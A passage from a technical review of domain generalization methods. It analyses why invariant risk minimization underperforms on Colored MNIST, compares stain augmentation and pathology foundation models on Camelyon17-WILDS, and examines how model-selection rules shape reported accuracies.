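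| IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ | 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The second and third predictors both have a penalty of zero, but the third has the lower training loss, so IRMv1 selects it. As $\lambda$ grows, the weight on colour rises from 0.25 to 0.33, so the penalty makes the predictor rely more on the cue it is supposed to remove.

The third predictor's penalty can be zero even though its outputs differ from the average labels in both domains. When shape and colour are both $+1$, it outputs 0.956, while the average label is 0.946 in one domain and 0.929 in the other. When shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$, it outputs 0.294, while the averages are 0.385 and 0.500. The larger output is too high and the smaller one too low, so multiplying both by the same factor would improve one and worsen the other. In each domain, these two effects cancel exactly. Exact IRM rules this predictor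 out because an output of 0.294 corresponds to different average labels in the two domains.

Adding training domains with the same label noise doesn't remove the extra solutions, because the gradient is a linear function of the colour flip rate. If it is zero at two rates, it is zero at every rate. IRMv1 would switch to the shape predictor only if the average flip rate in training rose to about 0.29.

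A table of accuracies would not show this failure. The formulas always give colour a smaller weight than shape, so all three predictors choose the label that shape indicates and are right 90% of the time, in training and at test. A comparison on such a variant needs to report the loss as well.

The extra solutions exist only when less than 14.6% of the labels are noisy, or less than 7.7% with the logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes. The original Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, which makes ERM fail but also prevents IRMv1 from failing through these extra solutions.

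Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks with squared loss, using 100 random choices of hyperparameters for each method. On the original dataset, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. On the variant with 10% label noise, the two methods did about equally well. The calculation predicts that IRMv1 does worse than ERM on this variant, and that difference became clearer in a network that processed colour and digit separately.

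Even the exact IRM objective can lead to a poor predictor when there are several stable cues. In another example from the same paper, two cues each have a constant relation to the label. One gives a loss of 0.47 in every domain, while the other's loss varies by domain. If the second cue's loss is slightly lower in all the training domains, IRM selects that cue, even though in the worst domains that cue is hardly better than a constant prediction. Colored MNIST can't expose this problem because digit shape is its only stable cue.

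#### Sampling noise and very large penalties

The calculations so far assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, even shape doesn't predict the label equally well in both domains. With 25,000 images per domain, the difference between the rates at which shape agrees with the label has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. That is far too small to confuse shape with colour, but a penalty weight of 91,000 magnifies it. Even if the network adjusts its confidence to the average of the two domains, the remaining penalty adds about 0.8 to the objective on average, while using shape lowers the loss by only 0.26 compared with a constant output. In this simple model, a constant output would often be the true minimum of the objective that Arjovsky and colleagues used.

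Kamath and colleagues give an example of this with three training domains. With exact probabilities, IRMv1 finds the shape predictor. When they change the noise rates by half a percentage point or less, the result barely changes at small penalty weights, but above a certain weight the solution suddenly becomes the constant predictor. Increasing the weight until the penalty is nearly zero is therefore a poor way to tune the method.

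### Where training starts

If a constant output can be the minimum, the starting point matters. A new network has logits near zero, where the penalty is also almost zero. If the network begins to learn shape, $a$ grows from 0 towards 1.10. The penalty gradient is zero at both ends, but its size reaches 0.064 in between. Squaring that, summing over both domains and multiplying by 91,000 gives a penalty of about 740, whereas learning shape eventually reduces the loss by 0.26. Gradient descent won't normally cross such a barrier. A network can take other routes, for example by using some colour on the way, but a large penalty from the first step makes it difficult to learn anything.

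*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* describes a programmer's attempt to reproduce the experiment. When the penalty weight was too high, the network gave the same output for every image and stayed at 50% accuracy. The reproduction came close to the published scores after the programmer tried many hyperparameters and "various tricks", but training remained unstable across seeds.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, trained networks from random weights with nine methods, including IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr. All nine failed at each of five penalty weights, even though Zhang and colleagues picked the penalty weight and the stopping point by test accuracy, which gives a method its best chance.

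Most authors avoid the problem by training with ERM first, as in the 190 steps of the original experiment. This helped most of the methods, but the results depended heavily on how long the ERM phase lasted. Zhang and colleagues tried 50 to 250 epochs and found that too much pretraining could lower performance by more than 20%. The best length also varied between methods, so giving them all the same schedule can favour whichever method it suits. Ramé and colleagues used the schedule tuned for IRM throughout their rerun, which makes Fishr's lead over IRM more convincing.

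The table shows test accuracies for the six methods that Zhang and colleagues studied further. IGA penalizes differences between the domains' average gradients, and CLOvE penalizes poor calibration, meaning confidence that doesn't match accuracy. For the middle column, Zhang and colleagues also chose the length of pretraining by test accuracy.

| Method | Random start | After ERM pretraining | On frozen rich features |
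|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 69.9% |
| Fishr | 53.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 49.8% | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| IGA | 51.8% | 50.7% | 70.0% |
| CLOvE | 43.9% | 63.7% | 68.4% |
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 35.6% |

A network trained without colour reached 72.1% in the same study.

#### Drifting away from the solution

The difficulty of reaching a solution that ignores colour would matter less if the penalties could keep a network there. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on data without colour, so that it relied on shape alone. They then continued training on Colored MNIST with each of the six methods, using the largest penalty weight in the search range. Test accuracy fell in all six cases as the networks began to use colour.

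They suggest that the penalties may have unwanted solutions like those that Kamath and colleagues found, or that they may be too weak. For IRMv1, those particular solutions don't exist with 25% label noise, but overfitting could produce other unwanted ones. If a network fits every training label with high confidence, the loss and its gradient are close to zero in both domains, and so is the penalty, whatever features the network uses. The network in the original experiment has about 300,000 weights and only 50,000 training images, and ERM's training accuracy shows that memorization had begun within 501 steps.

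Lin (2022) makes this argument in general form in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* and shows that IRM turns into ERM when the network overfits. In Lin's experiments, IRM methods that worked in the usual settings performed much worse after a slight increase in network size or a reduction in training data. Replacing the small network in the original code with a larger one could therefore cause the same problem. Because of this overfitting, a penalty near zero on the training images doesn't prove invariance. Computing the same penalty on held-out images from the training domains would be a better check.

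#### Learning both cues first

Zhang and colleagues propose separating learning features from choosing among them. Their procedure, Bonsai, first trains an ordinary network and divides the training images into those it classifies correctly and those it doesn't. It then trains a second network to classify both groups well. On Colored MNIST, the first network mostly relies on colour, which gives the right label in one group and the wrong label in the other, so the second network has to use another cue. Finally, a third network learns to reproduce the outputs of the first two, and its features contain both cues.

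With these features frozen, all six methods reached between 68.4% and 70.4%, whereas after ERM pretraining they differed by as much as 18 points. Many of the apparent differences between penalties on Colored MNIST are therefore probably differences in how easy they are to optimize. ERM still reached only 35.6% on the same features, so even when both cues are available, something in the training has to favour the stable one.

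### When shape is the stronger cue

Some methods solve Colored MNIST without comparing domains. They select the second-easiest feature to learn and rely on the assumption that it is the right one. Colored MNIST can't test this assumption because its easiest feature is misleading by design.

Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the noise rates so that shape predicts the label better than colour does, and called this variant InverseColoredMNIST. ERM should do reasonably well on it, and a method that has learned which cue is stable should do well on both versions.

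| Method | Colored MNIST | Shape as the stronger cue |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 69.9% | 80.3% |
| V-REx | 69.9% | 84.0% |
| Fishr | 69.4% | 82.6% |
| ERM | 35.6% | 71.7% |
| PI | 70.9% | 51.0% |

The first four rows use frozen Bonsai features. PI ("predict then interpolate") represents the methods that look for the second-easiest feature. It has the highest score in the table on the original dataset but is no better than guessing on the variant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all such methods fail this way. They tested only PI on the variant, but the others they cite make the same assumption. One of these, LfF ("learning from failure"), was also among the nine methods that failed on the original dataset when trained from random weights.

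The invariance penalties pass the test, and V-REx scores 12 points above ERM on the variant. We can't say how close that is to the best possible score because Zhang and colleagues don't state the new noise rates. The experiment is easy to repeat with other rates, and it is a sensible control for any new method that scores well on Colored MNIST. For example, the method by Pal and colleagues adds noise to the most predictive features. Testing it on a dataset where the most predictive feature is the stable one would show how much the added noise hurts performance.

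### Results since 2025

Recent experiments still rely on the same workarounds. In the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), networks train with ERM for 400 steps before the penalties start, and IRM and V-REx then train for only 200 more. The hyperparameter ranges are also based on test performance, which the thesis describes as the practice in earlier work. Its experiments include the quantile method that Eastwood and colleagues introduced in 2022, so the setup may be older than the thesis.

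*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) lists these accuracies on the original test domain:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% |
| IRM | 66.8% |
| BIRM (Lin's Bayesian version) | 69.8% |
| Meta-IRM | 70.5% |
| A-IRM | 72.3% |

IRM's score is almost the same as in 2019. A-IRM, the paper's proposed method, comes close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images, but it does so by changing the training domains. IRM trained on hand-picked colour flip rates of 0.2 and 0.8 reaches about the same accuracy in the paper. With those two rates, colour predicts the label correctly in exactly half of the pooled training images, so the best ERM classifier would use shape even without a penalty. A-IRM's lead is therefore little evidence that the IRM penalty has become easier to use on the original domains.

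*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) also uses an easier task, with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.4 in training. Colour then predicts the label correctly in 75% of the pooled images, as often as shape does, and shape is clearly the better cue in the second domain. A method that only gave more weight to the second domain would learn to follow shape. Scores on this version aren't comparable with those in the tables above.

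*GRIT* (2025) keeps the original flip rates and compares IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr with methods that are also given pairs of images that differ only in the spurious feature. Its validation images have flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so tuning never uses data in which the colour rule is reversed. This is stricter than the 2019 protocol, but it makes model selection harder because, averaged over the three rates, a classifier that uses colour is right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for one that uses shape.

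Outside this exact task, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* reports that IRM's worst-group accuracy improves more than ERM's as the training domains become more diverse. It also suggests that invariance methods are most fragile when both diversity and sample size are small.

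## What raises accuracy on the unseen hospital

The large gains in accuracy on Camelyon17-WILDS came from varying the stain colours during training and from starting with networks pretrained on other images. Invariance penalties have mostly failed to help there, although one raised test accuracy by about 50 points in the original Colored MNIST experiment.

### The 2021 baselines

Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, from random weights with ten seeds for each method. They compared ERM and IRM with CORAL, which matches feature means and covariances across the training hospitals, and Group DRO, which gives more weight to the training hospital with the highest loss.

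| Method | Accuracy at the test hospital | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3% | 6.4 |
| Group DRO | 68.4% | 7.3 |
| IRM | 64.2% | 8.1 |
| CORAL | 59.5% | 7.7 |

ERM reached 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 22.9 points more than at the test hospital. None of the other methods beat it on the test patches. Koh and colleagues point out that CORAL was designed for domain adaptation and Group DRO for subpopulation shift. Group DRO also has little room to improve on ERM here, because ERM makes few errors at the training hospitals and so leaves little loss to shift from one hospital to another.

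The ERM baseline has hardly changed since. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* used the same training setup in 2026 and got 96.6% on the in-distribution validation patches, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals. An ERM score near 70% in a new paper therefore probably means that the network started from random weights and trained without stain augmentation, and it is not a sign of a badly tuned baseline.

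### Varying the stain during training

Laboratories colour lymph node tissue with two dyes. Hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. The strength of each dye differs between laboratories, and stain colour jitter imitates this by changing the dyes at random in every training patch:

1. Take the negative logarithm of each pixel's red, green and blue values. Each dye absorbs a share of the light, so the effects of several dyes multiply in the image and add up after the logarithm.
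2. Multiply the result by the inverse of a fixed matrix $M$, which lists how strongly each dye absorbs each colour. This gives an estimated amount of hematoxylin, of eosin and of a third, brown dye that ordinary slides don't contain.
3. Multiply these amounts by a random factor $\alpha$ between $1-\sigma$ and $1+\sigma$, and add a random number $\beta$ between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$.
4. Multiply by $M$ and undo the logarithm. The new patch shows the same cells in slightly different colours.

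As a formula, with $x$ the original pixel and $x'$ the new one:

$$S = -\log(x)\,M^{-1}, \qquad x' = \exp\left[-(\alpha S + \beta)\,M\right]$$

Gao and colleagues tried 0.05 and 0.1 for $\sigma$. The scale of the pixel values matters when reimplementing the method. If white is 1, its logarithm is 0, so the random factor leaves empty glass unchanged. If white is 255, a factor of 0.9 for all three dyes turns empty glass grey, with a value of about 147.

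They compared the jitter with other augmentations and with three invariance methods, using the DenseNet-121 from random weights and 20 seeds:

| Training | What it does | ID validation | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no augmentation | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| Stain colour jitter | varies the dyes | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| RandAugment | applies random standard edits, such as rotations and contrast changes | 94.9% | 75.3% |
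| LISA | mixes patches with the same label from different hospitals | 91.0% | 73.6% |
| MixUp | blends random pairs of patches | 86.9% | 69.4% |
| CutMix | pastes part of one patch into another | 84.7% | 60.9% |
| DANN | trains features that hide the hospital | 86.1% | 64.5% |
| IRM | penalizes features that need a different classifier in each hospital | 88.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepCORAL | matches feature means and covariances | 92.3% | 62.3% |

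Stain jitter raised accuracy by 25 points over plain ERM, and RandAugment, the best of the generic augmentations, raised it by 10. Jitter also made results more stable, reducing the standard deviation between single runs from about 12 points to about 4, as calculated from standard errors of 2.6 and 0.9 points over 20 seeds. The three invariance methods again scored slightly below ERM, although CORAL trailed by only 3 points here, compared with 11 in 2021.

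#### Why randomize only some of the differences?

Gao and colleagues divide the features that vary between hospitals into those useful for recognising a tumour at a new hospital, such as the signs of cancer stage mentioned earlier, and useless ones, such as stain colour. A generic edit such as a rotation doesn't change the stain, while a method that removes every difference between hospitals discards the useful features too. They therefore recommend "targeted" augmentation, which randomises only the useless features.

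Their linear model makes this argument precise. Without augmentation, the expected extra error on new domains is at least $C(1 - D/k)$, the bound introduced earlier for $D$ training domains and $k$ domain-dependent feature dimensions. If augmentation randomizes all $k$ dimensions, the extra error is exactly $C$, regardless of the number of training domains. If it randomizes only the useless dimensions, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log D / D$, because the model has far fewer dimensions to learn from the same domains.

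That result holds only when $D$ is large enough. The theorem's condition requires at least 29 training domains even for a single useful dimension, and Camelyon17-WILDS has three. The theory therefore gives a reason why targeted augmentation could work, but only the experiment shows that it works with so few hospitals.

The 90.5% accuracy on Camelyon17 shows that randomizing stain colour helps, but Gao and colleagues did not test whether preserving the signs of cancer stage matters. They ran a comparable test on wildlife photographs, pasting animals onto new backgrounds. Using only backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species gave an F1 score of 36.5, while using any background gave 34.7, so keeping the information about habitat helped.

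### Mixing frequencies instead of stains

Stain jitter requires knowing that the stain is what varies. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an augmentation that doesn't require this knowledge. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The method mixes the amplitudes of a training image with those of an image from another domain but keeps the training image's phases. Cell outlines depend mainly on phase, so they survive, while colour and contrast move towards those of the other image. The method then blends in some of the other image's pixels to restore fine detail.

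| Augmentation during fine-tuning | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 91.4% |
| Pixels only | 87.5% | 69.8% |
| Frequencies only | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Both | 98.7% | 96.3% |

The 96.3% is higher than the result with stain jitter, but it measures domain adaptation rather than domain generalization, because Wang and colleagues first trained their network on unlabelled images that included the target domain. That step probably accounts for most of the improvement over ERM, since accuracy was already 91.4% without the new augmentation. Accuracy fell to 69.8% with pixel blending alone, which fits the idea that an augmentation does harm when it distorts the cells.

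They also measured how well a network can learn to tell groups of augmented patches apart. The middle column of the next table shows how well it distinguished hospitals among patches of the same class, and the last column shows how well it distinguished tumour from normal tissue within a hospital.

| Augmentation | Error in telling hospitals apart | Error in telling classes apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 18.9% |
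| RandAugment | 18.1% | 18.6% |
| Stain colour jitter | 2.9% | 11.6% |
| Frequencies and pixels | 12.0% | 7.3% |

Without augmentation, networks recognise the hospital much more easily than the tumour. RandAugment makes the hospital hardest to recognise, but tumour classifiers trained with it reach only about 75% accuracy at the test hospital. With stain jitter, a network can still identify the hospital 97% of the time, yet tumour classifiers trained with the same jitter reach 90.5% at the test hospital. An augmentation can therefore raise accuracy a lot without making the hospitals look alike. The hospital-recognition results come from separate networks trained for that task, so they don't show which features a tumour classifier uses.

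### Thirty algorithms with a pretrained network

The largest comparison on tissue images comes from Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*. They tested 30 algorithms on three tasks:

- finding tumour in the Camelyon17-WILDS patches, with five hospitals as domains;
- telling dividing cells from lookalikes in MIDOG22, with five tumour types from humans and dogs;
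- finding tumour in HISTOPANTUM, a new dataset with four types of cancer.

They held out each of the 14 domains in turn and trained every algorithm nine times, on the full data and again on a small sample. That makes 7,560 runs. All networks were of the ResNet50 type and started from pretrained weights, in nearly all cases from ImageNet photographs. The table shows eight of the algorithms, ordered by average F1 score on the full datasets:

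| Algorithm | Camelyon17, accuracy | Camelyon17 with 1% of the data, accuracy | MIDOG22, F1 | HISTOPANTUM, F1 | Average F1, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining on tissue | 95.4% | 94.9% | 76.1 | 91.7 | 87.7 |
| Stain augmentation | 96.4% | 90.2% | 76.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| ARM | 94.7% | 88.3% | 73.4 | 88.6 | 85.5 |
| Stain normalization | 93.3% | 92.0% | 73.9 | 86.2 | 84.3 |
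| CORAL | 96.0% | 85.3% | 74.9 | 78.0 | 82.9 |
| ERM | 95.6% | 88.2% | 74.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| Group DRO | 94.6% | 88.1% | 74.5 | 78.6 | 82.5 |
| IRM | 94.9% | 88.1% | 72.9 | 78.9 | 82.1 |

Ordinary ERM on a network pretrained on 19 million unlabelled tissue patches ranks first overall, and ERM with stain augmentation ranks second. But the pretrained network's lead comes almost entirely from HISTOPANTUM, whose slides belong to the same public collection as the pretraining patches, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). Zamanitajeddin and colleagues themselves call that comparison unfair. On the other two tasks, the pretrained network's average F1 score is only 0.6 points above that of ERM without this pretraining, and stain augmentation scores slightly higher than both.

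On the full Camelyon17 data, plain ERM has the third-highest accuracy of the 30 algorithms, 0.8 points behind stain augmentation. CORAL, which came last in 2021 with 59.5%, is now second with 96.0%. CORAL's penalty is much the same as before, but the network now starts from pretrained weights and trains on four hospitals instead of three, and its score is an average over five test hospitals, some of them easier than the official one. DomainBed, the software used for this comparison, normally applies random colour changes to training photographs, so the ERM baseline may already include a crude form of stain augmentation.

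Pretraining on tissue matters more when labels are scarce. When the training data is cut to 1% of the patches, the network pretrained on tissue loses half a point on Camelyon17, while ERM from ImageNet weights loses more than seven. Stain normalization, which recolours every patch to match one reference image, beats ERM on the small sample but not on the full data. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues recommend augmentation over normalization, partly because normalization adds a processing step that can be unstable.

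### Pathology foundation models

A pathology foundation model is a large network trained on millions of tissue patches, usually without labels, so that others can reuse its features. Researchers now use Camelyon17-WILDS to test these features as well as training methods. *THUNDER* (2025), for example, benchmarks 23 foundation models on 16 datasets, including Camelyon17-WILDS.

Koyun froze the features of eight models, trained a linear classifier on 14,000 labelled patches from one hospital, and tested it on patches from another, covering all 20 ordered pairs of hospitals. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a random tumour patch gets a higher tumour score than a random normal one. CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions, averaged 0.849, while the pathology models UNI and Virchow2 averaged 0.994 and 0.995. With a single training hospital, the classifier had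 no differences between hospitals to learn from, so a search for invariance across training domains can't explain these scores.

But AUROC can stay high when accuracy drops, because it doesn't depend on the decision threshold. In the earlier example where every patch at the new hospital is darker, tumour patches are still darker than normal ones, so the AUROC would be a perfect 1 while accuracy would fall to 50%.

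The threshold can matter even with good features. In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) used the official split and frozen features from the foundation model Phikon. Their classifier, which averages its predictions over many plausible decision boundaries, missed up to 90% fewer tumour patches than other classifiers, with the largest gains under distribution shift. However, each neural network in the comparison was run only once. Zheng and colleagues also note that the results are not a standard leaderboard entry, because the features come from outside the benchmark.

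Fine-tuning a general model also works well. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on the Camelyon17 patches and reached 96.0% accuracy at the test hospital, or 97.1% with stain jitter. Jitter added only about one point here, compared with 25 for a network trained from scratch, so good features and stain augmentation apparently solve much of the same problem.

#### Were the test slides in the pretraining data?

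If a foundation model had trained on the Camelyon slides, the test hospital would no longer be unseen. Two surveys, *A new era in computational pathology* and *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*, list the sources of the best-known models:

| Model | Source of the pretraining slides |
|---|---|
| UNI | two Boston hospitals and GTEx, a research collection of tissue |
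| Phikon | TCGA |
| Prov-GigaPath | Providence, a US health system |
| Virchow | Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center |
| Virchow2 | Memorial Sloan Kettering and institutions around the world |

None of these entries mentions Camelyon, though the one for Virchow2 is too vague to rule it out. Direct leakage therefore looks unlikely for most of these models. Pretraining may still help indirectly, because a model trained on slides from many laboratories has probably processed slides with similar stains and from similar scanners. The network that supplies the features may therefore have been trained on colours like the test hospital's, even though the classifier was not trained on slides from that hospital.

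### High accuracy with the hospital still visible

Features that transfer this well can still contain a lot of information about the hospital. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 foundation models on PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 34 medical centres and includes Camelyon patches, and found robustness problems in all of them. According to a summary by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, the hospital can be identified from the models' features with 88 to 98% accuracy.

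The models still differ in how strongly their features reflect the hospital. On a sample of Camelyon patches, the features of Phikon-v2 group mainly by hospital, while those of Virchow2 group first by tumour and normal tissue and then by hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compares how strongly cancer type and hospital determine a patch's 50 nearest neighbours in feature space. Virchow2 was the only model in which cancer type had more influence than hospital.

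This is unsurprising given how these models learn. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) explains that self-supervised training rewards features that capture any recurring structure, including the marks of a laboratory as well as biological patterns. Those marks become dangerous when they correlate with the label. BIFOLD describes a classifier that called a clearly malignant patch normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

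Features that carry a lot of information about the hospital can score very well on Camelyon17-WILDS and still lead to errors in a project where most of the cancer cases come from one clinic. The benchmark can't be used to detect this danger because its classes are balanced, so recognising the hospital doesn't help a classifier.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours while deliberately varying the stain and the scanner. Foundation models such as UNI-v2 and Virchow performed fairly well despite these changes, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. Kömen and colleagues found that correcting the features after pretraining considerably reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

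### Crediting the right ingredient

Suppose a paper reports that a new invariance method reaches 93% accuracy at the test hospital. That would be remarkable for a network trained from random weights on images with unaltered colours, but if the network was pretrained, ERM might score higher. The score alone doesn't show that the method learned anything from the differences between hospitals, because stain jitter or better features can produce the same accuracy without using hospital labels.

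A researcher can credit a gain in accuracy to the method only if ERM has the same network, starting weights, augmentations and unlabelled data. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* takes this approach to examine how much of the gap between centres a better representation closes alone, and how much requires an explicit invariance objective. Its controls include frozen foundation models and an ImageNet network with a matching architecture.

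Even a fair comparison of methods is difficult on Camelyon17-WILDS. Models trained from random weights have plenty of room for improvement, but their scores vary by many points between seeds. Pretraining makes scores much steadier, but ERM accuracy is then already near 96%, and some of the remaining errors involve ambiguous patches at tumour borders or wrong labels.

A hospital that wants to use a classifier has little reason to care which part of the method made it accurate. It should use what pathologists know about stains, and start from good features, when they are available, rather than random weights. Gao and colleagues argue more generally that when a few training domains can't determine which features will transfer, prior knowledge has to supply the missing information. The benchmark's second leaderboard track permits such knowledge.

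For deployment, the useful comparison is between complete systems that use every available aid. But the knowledge behind those aids covers only the variation that someone anticipated. Stain jitter, for example, prepares a network for stronger or weaker dyes, but not for blurred scans or tissue changed by earlier treatment.

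## Choosing which trained model to report

Researchers train many networks with different learning rates, penalty weights and numbers of steps, then choose one whose accuracy they report. In ordinary machine learning, they choose by accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution as the test data. In domain generalization, they aren't supposed to have such data, because the test domain should stay unknown until the final evaluation. On Colored MNIST, the selection rule affects the scores more than the training method does.

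Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete until its developers specify a rule for model selection, because any such rule assumes something about how the test domain relates to the training data. IRM's score, for example, depends on the choice of penalty weight. With a weight of zero, IRM is the same as ERM, and with a very large weight it may learn nothing.

### The three rules in DomainBed

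DomainBed offers three ways to choose among sets of hyperparameters:

- Training-domain validation: hold out 20% of each training domain, pool these images and pick the network with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test data resembles the training data.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation: for each set of hyperparameters, train once without each training domain and measure accuracy on the missing one. Take the set with the best average and retrain on all the training domains. This assumes that training and test domains come from a common distribution of domains.
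- Oracle selection: pick the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, and they restrict it. Each method gets 20 evaluations on the test domain, one for each random set of hyperparameters. They do not allow early stopping, so only the final network of each run can be selected. They repeated the search three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

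These are the average accuracies over the three Colored MNIST domains for five of the nine methods in the first release. MMD, like CORAL, makes feature distributions similar across domains, but it uses a more general measure of the difference.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 52.0% | 32.2% | 61.2% |
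| CORAL | 51.7% | 29.9% | 57.6% |
| MMD | 51.8% | 42.6% | 63.4% |

With training-domain validation, all nine methods score within half a point of each other. With oracle selection, IRM leads ERM by 11.7 points. The search therefore produced IRM networks that largely ignore colour, but training-domain validation didn't select them.

The first release did not include V-REx. In the 2021 version, V-REx scored within a point of ERM with training-domain validation. But it had earlier reached 69.3% on the reversed domain when Zhang and colleagues chose its settings by test accuracy.

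A single dataset can also change which method ranks higher overall. With oracle selection, IRM averages 69.2% across all seven DomainBed datasets, and ERM averages 68.9%. Without Colored MNIST, ERM leads by almost two points.

### Why the first two rules fail on Colored MNIST

Suppose again that a network reads digits perfectly and follows colour on a share $s$ of the images where colour and shape conflict. When the reversed domain is the test domain, its expected accuracies are

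$$\text{validation accuracy} = 0.75 + 0.10\,s, \qquad \text{test accuracy} = 0.75 - 0.65\,s$$

Eliminating $s$ gives

$$\text{test accuracy} = 0.75 - 6.5\,(\text{validation accuracy} - 0.75)$$

For each point of validation accuracy that a network gains by relying more on colour, it loses 6.5 points of test accuracy. Choosing the network with the highest validation accuracy therefore favours one that always follows colour, which scores 85% in validation and 10% at test. Sampling noise won't change this outcome, because with about 9,300 validation images the standard error of validation accuracy is roughly 0.4 points. A larger search makes the outcome worse because it is more likely to include a network that follows colour consistently.

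Holding out one training domain for validation doesn't help in this round, because colour predicts the label well in both training domains. A network that learns the colour rule in one gets 80% or 90% accuracy in the other.

In the other two rounds, the rule fails for a different reason. One training domain now has the usual colour rule and the other the reversed one. A network trained on one of them learns its colour rule and is right on only 10 to 20% of the images in the other. A network that has learned nothing is right on 50%, so the rule prefers hyperparameters that prevent learning. If they still prevent it when the network is retrained on both domains, the test accuracy is again about 50%. The expected average over the three rounds is then

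$$\frac{50 + 50 + 10}{3} = 36.7\%$$

which is close to the measured 34.2% for ERM and 36.3% for IRM. With reasonable hyperparameters, ERM gets about 73% in those two rounds, so the low average comes from the selection rule.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that, across several datasets and methods, training-domain validation does better than leaving one domain out. For ERM the difference averages 3.2 points over the seven datasets, but Colored MNIST alone contributes 2.5 of those points. The other datasets give much weaker evidence against leaving one domain out.

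### How the original IRM settings were chosen

Arjovsky and colleagues used one of the three training domains in their regression experiments to set the penalty weight. For Colored MNIST, they defined two training domains and a test domain but mentioned no validation set or selection rule in their paper.

The released code doesn't resolve the question either, because it contains the hyperparameter values chosen in the random search, such as a learning rate of 0.0004898536566546834, but not the criterion for choosing them. The best evidence is still the statement by Kamath and colleagues that test accuracy influenced the choice.

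The settings probably could not have been found without test data, because with only these two training domains, both of the rules that avoid test data prefer networks that follow colour. IRM's 66.9% in the original experiment is therefore best read as an oracle score. It shows that the penalty can lead a network to ignore colour, but not that a developer without data from the reversed domain would have found the right settings.

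People can also select on the test domain without planning to, as when they keep adjusting a reproduction until it comes close to a published test score. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* is an example.

### A separate hospital for validation

For Camelyon17-WILDS, Koh and colleagues set aside a fourth hospital, number 1 in the data, for choosing hyperparameters and the stopping point. They compared this rule with selection on held-out patches from the training hospitals, using ERM:

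| Data used for selection | ID validation accuracy | Test hospital accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from the training hospitals | 98.7% | 65.8% |
| Patches from the validation hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |

Selecting the model on the validation hospital raised test accuracy by 4.5 points and lowered ID accuracy by 5.5 points. The improvement is about 1.8 times its standard error if the two sets of ten runs are independent, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. On the other five WILDS datasets in this comparison, the gain was at most 1.2 points.

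Koh and colleagues note that their result differs from DomainBed's, where validation on an unseen domain did worse. They suggest that WILDS datasets tend to have more domains, and that DomainBed's domains can be very different from each other, such as cartoons and photographs. The first explanation doesn't fit Camelyon17, which has only five hospitals. The procedures also differ. DomainBed leaves out a training domain, so it judges hyperparameters by networks trained on less data. Camelyon17's validation hospital is additional data that ERM never trains on.

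#### Why it predicts the test hospital poorly

A validation hospital is useful only if networks that do well there also do well elsewhere. Averages over ten runs, with standard deviations between runs in brackets, give little reason to expect this:

| Method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9% (3.1) | 70.3% (6.4) |
| Group DRO | 85.5% (2.2) | 68.4% (7.3) |
| IRM | 86.2% (1.4) | 64.2% (8.1) |
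| CORAL | 86.2% (1.4) | 59.5% (7.7) |

The methods' ranking at the test hospital is the reverse of their ranking at the validation hospital, apart from the tie between IRM and CORAL. A developer who chose a method by validation accuracy would have picked one of the two that did worst at the test hospital. But the validation scores are so close that their order could be due to chance.

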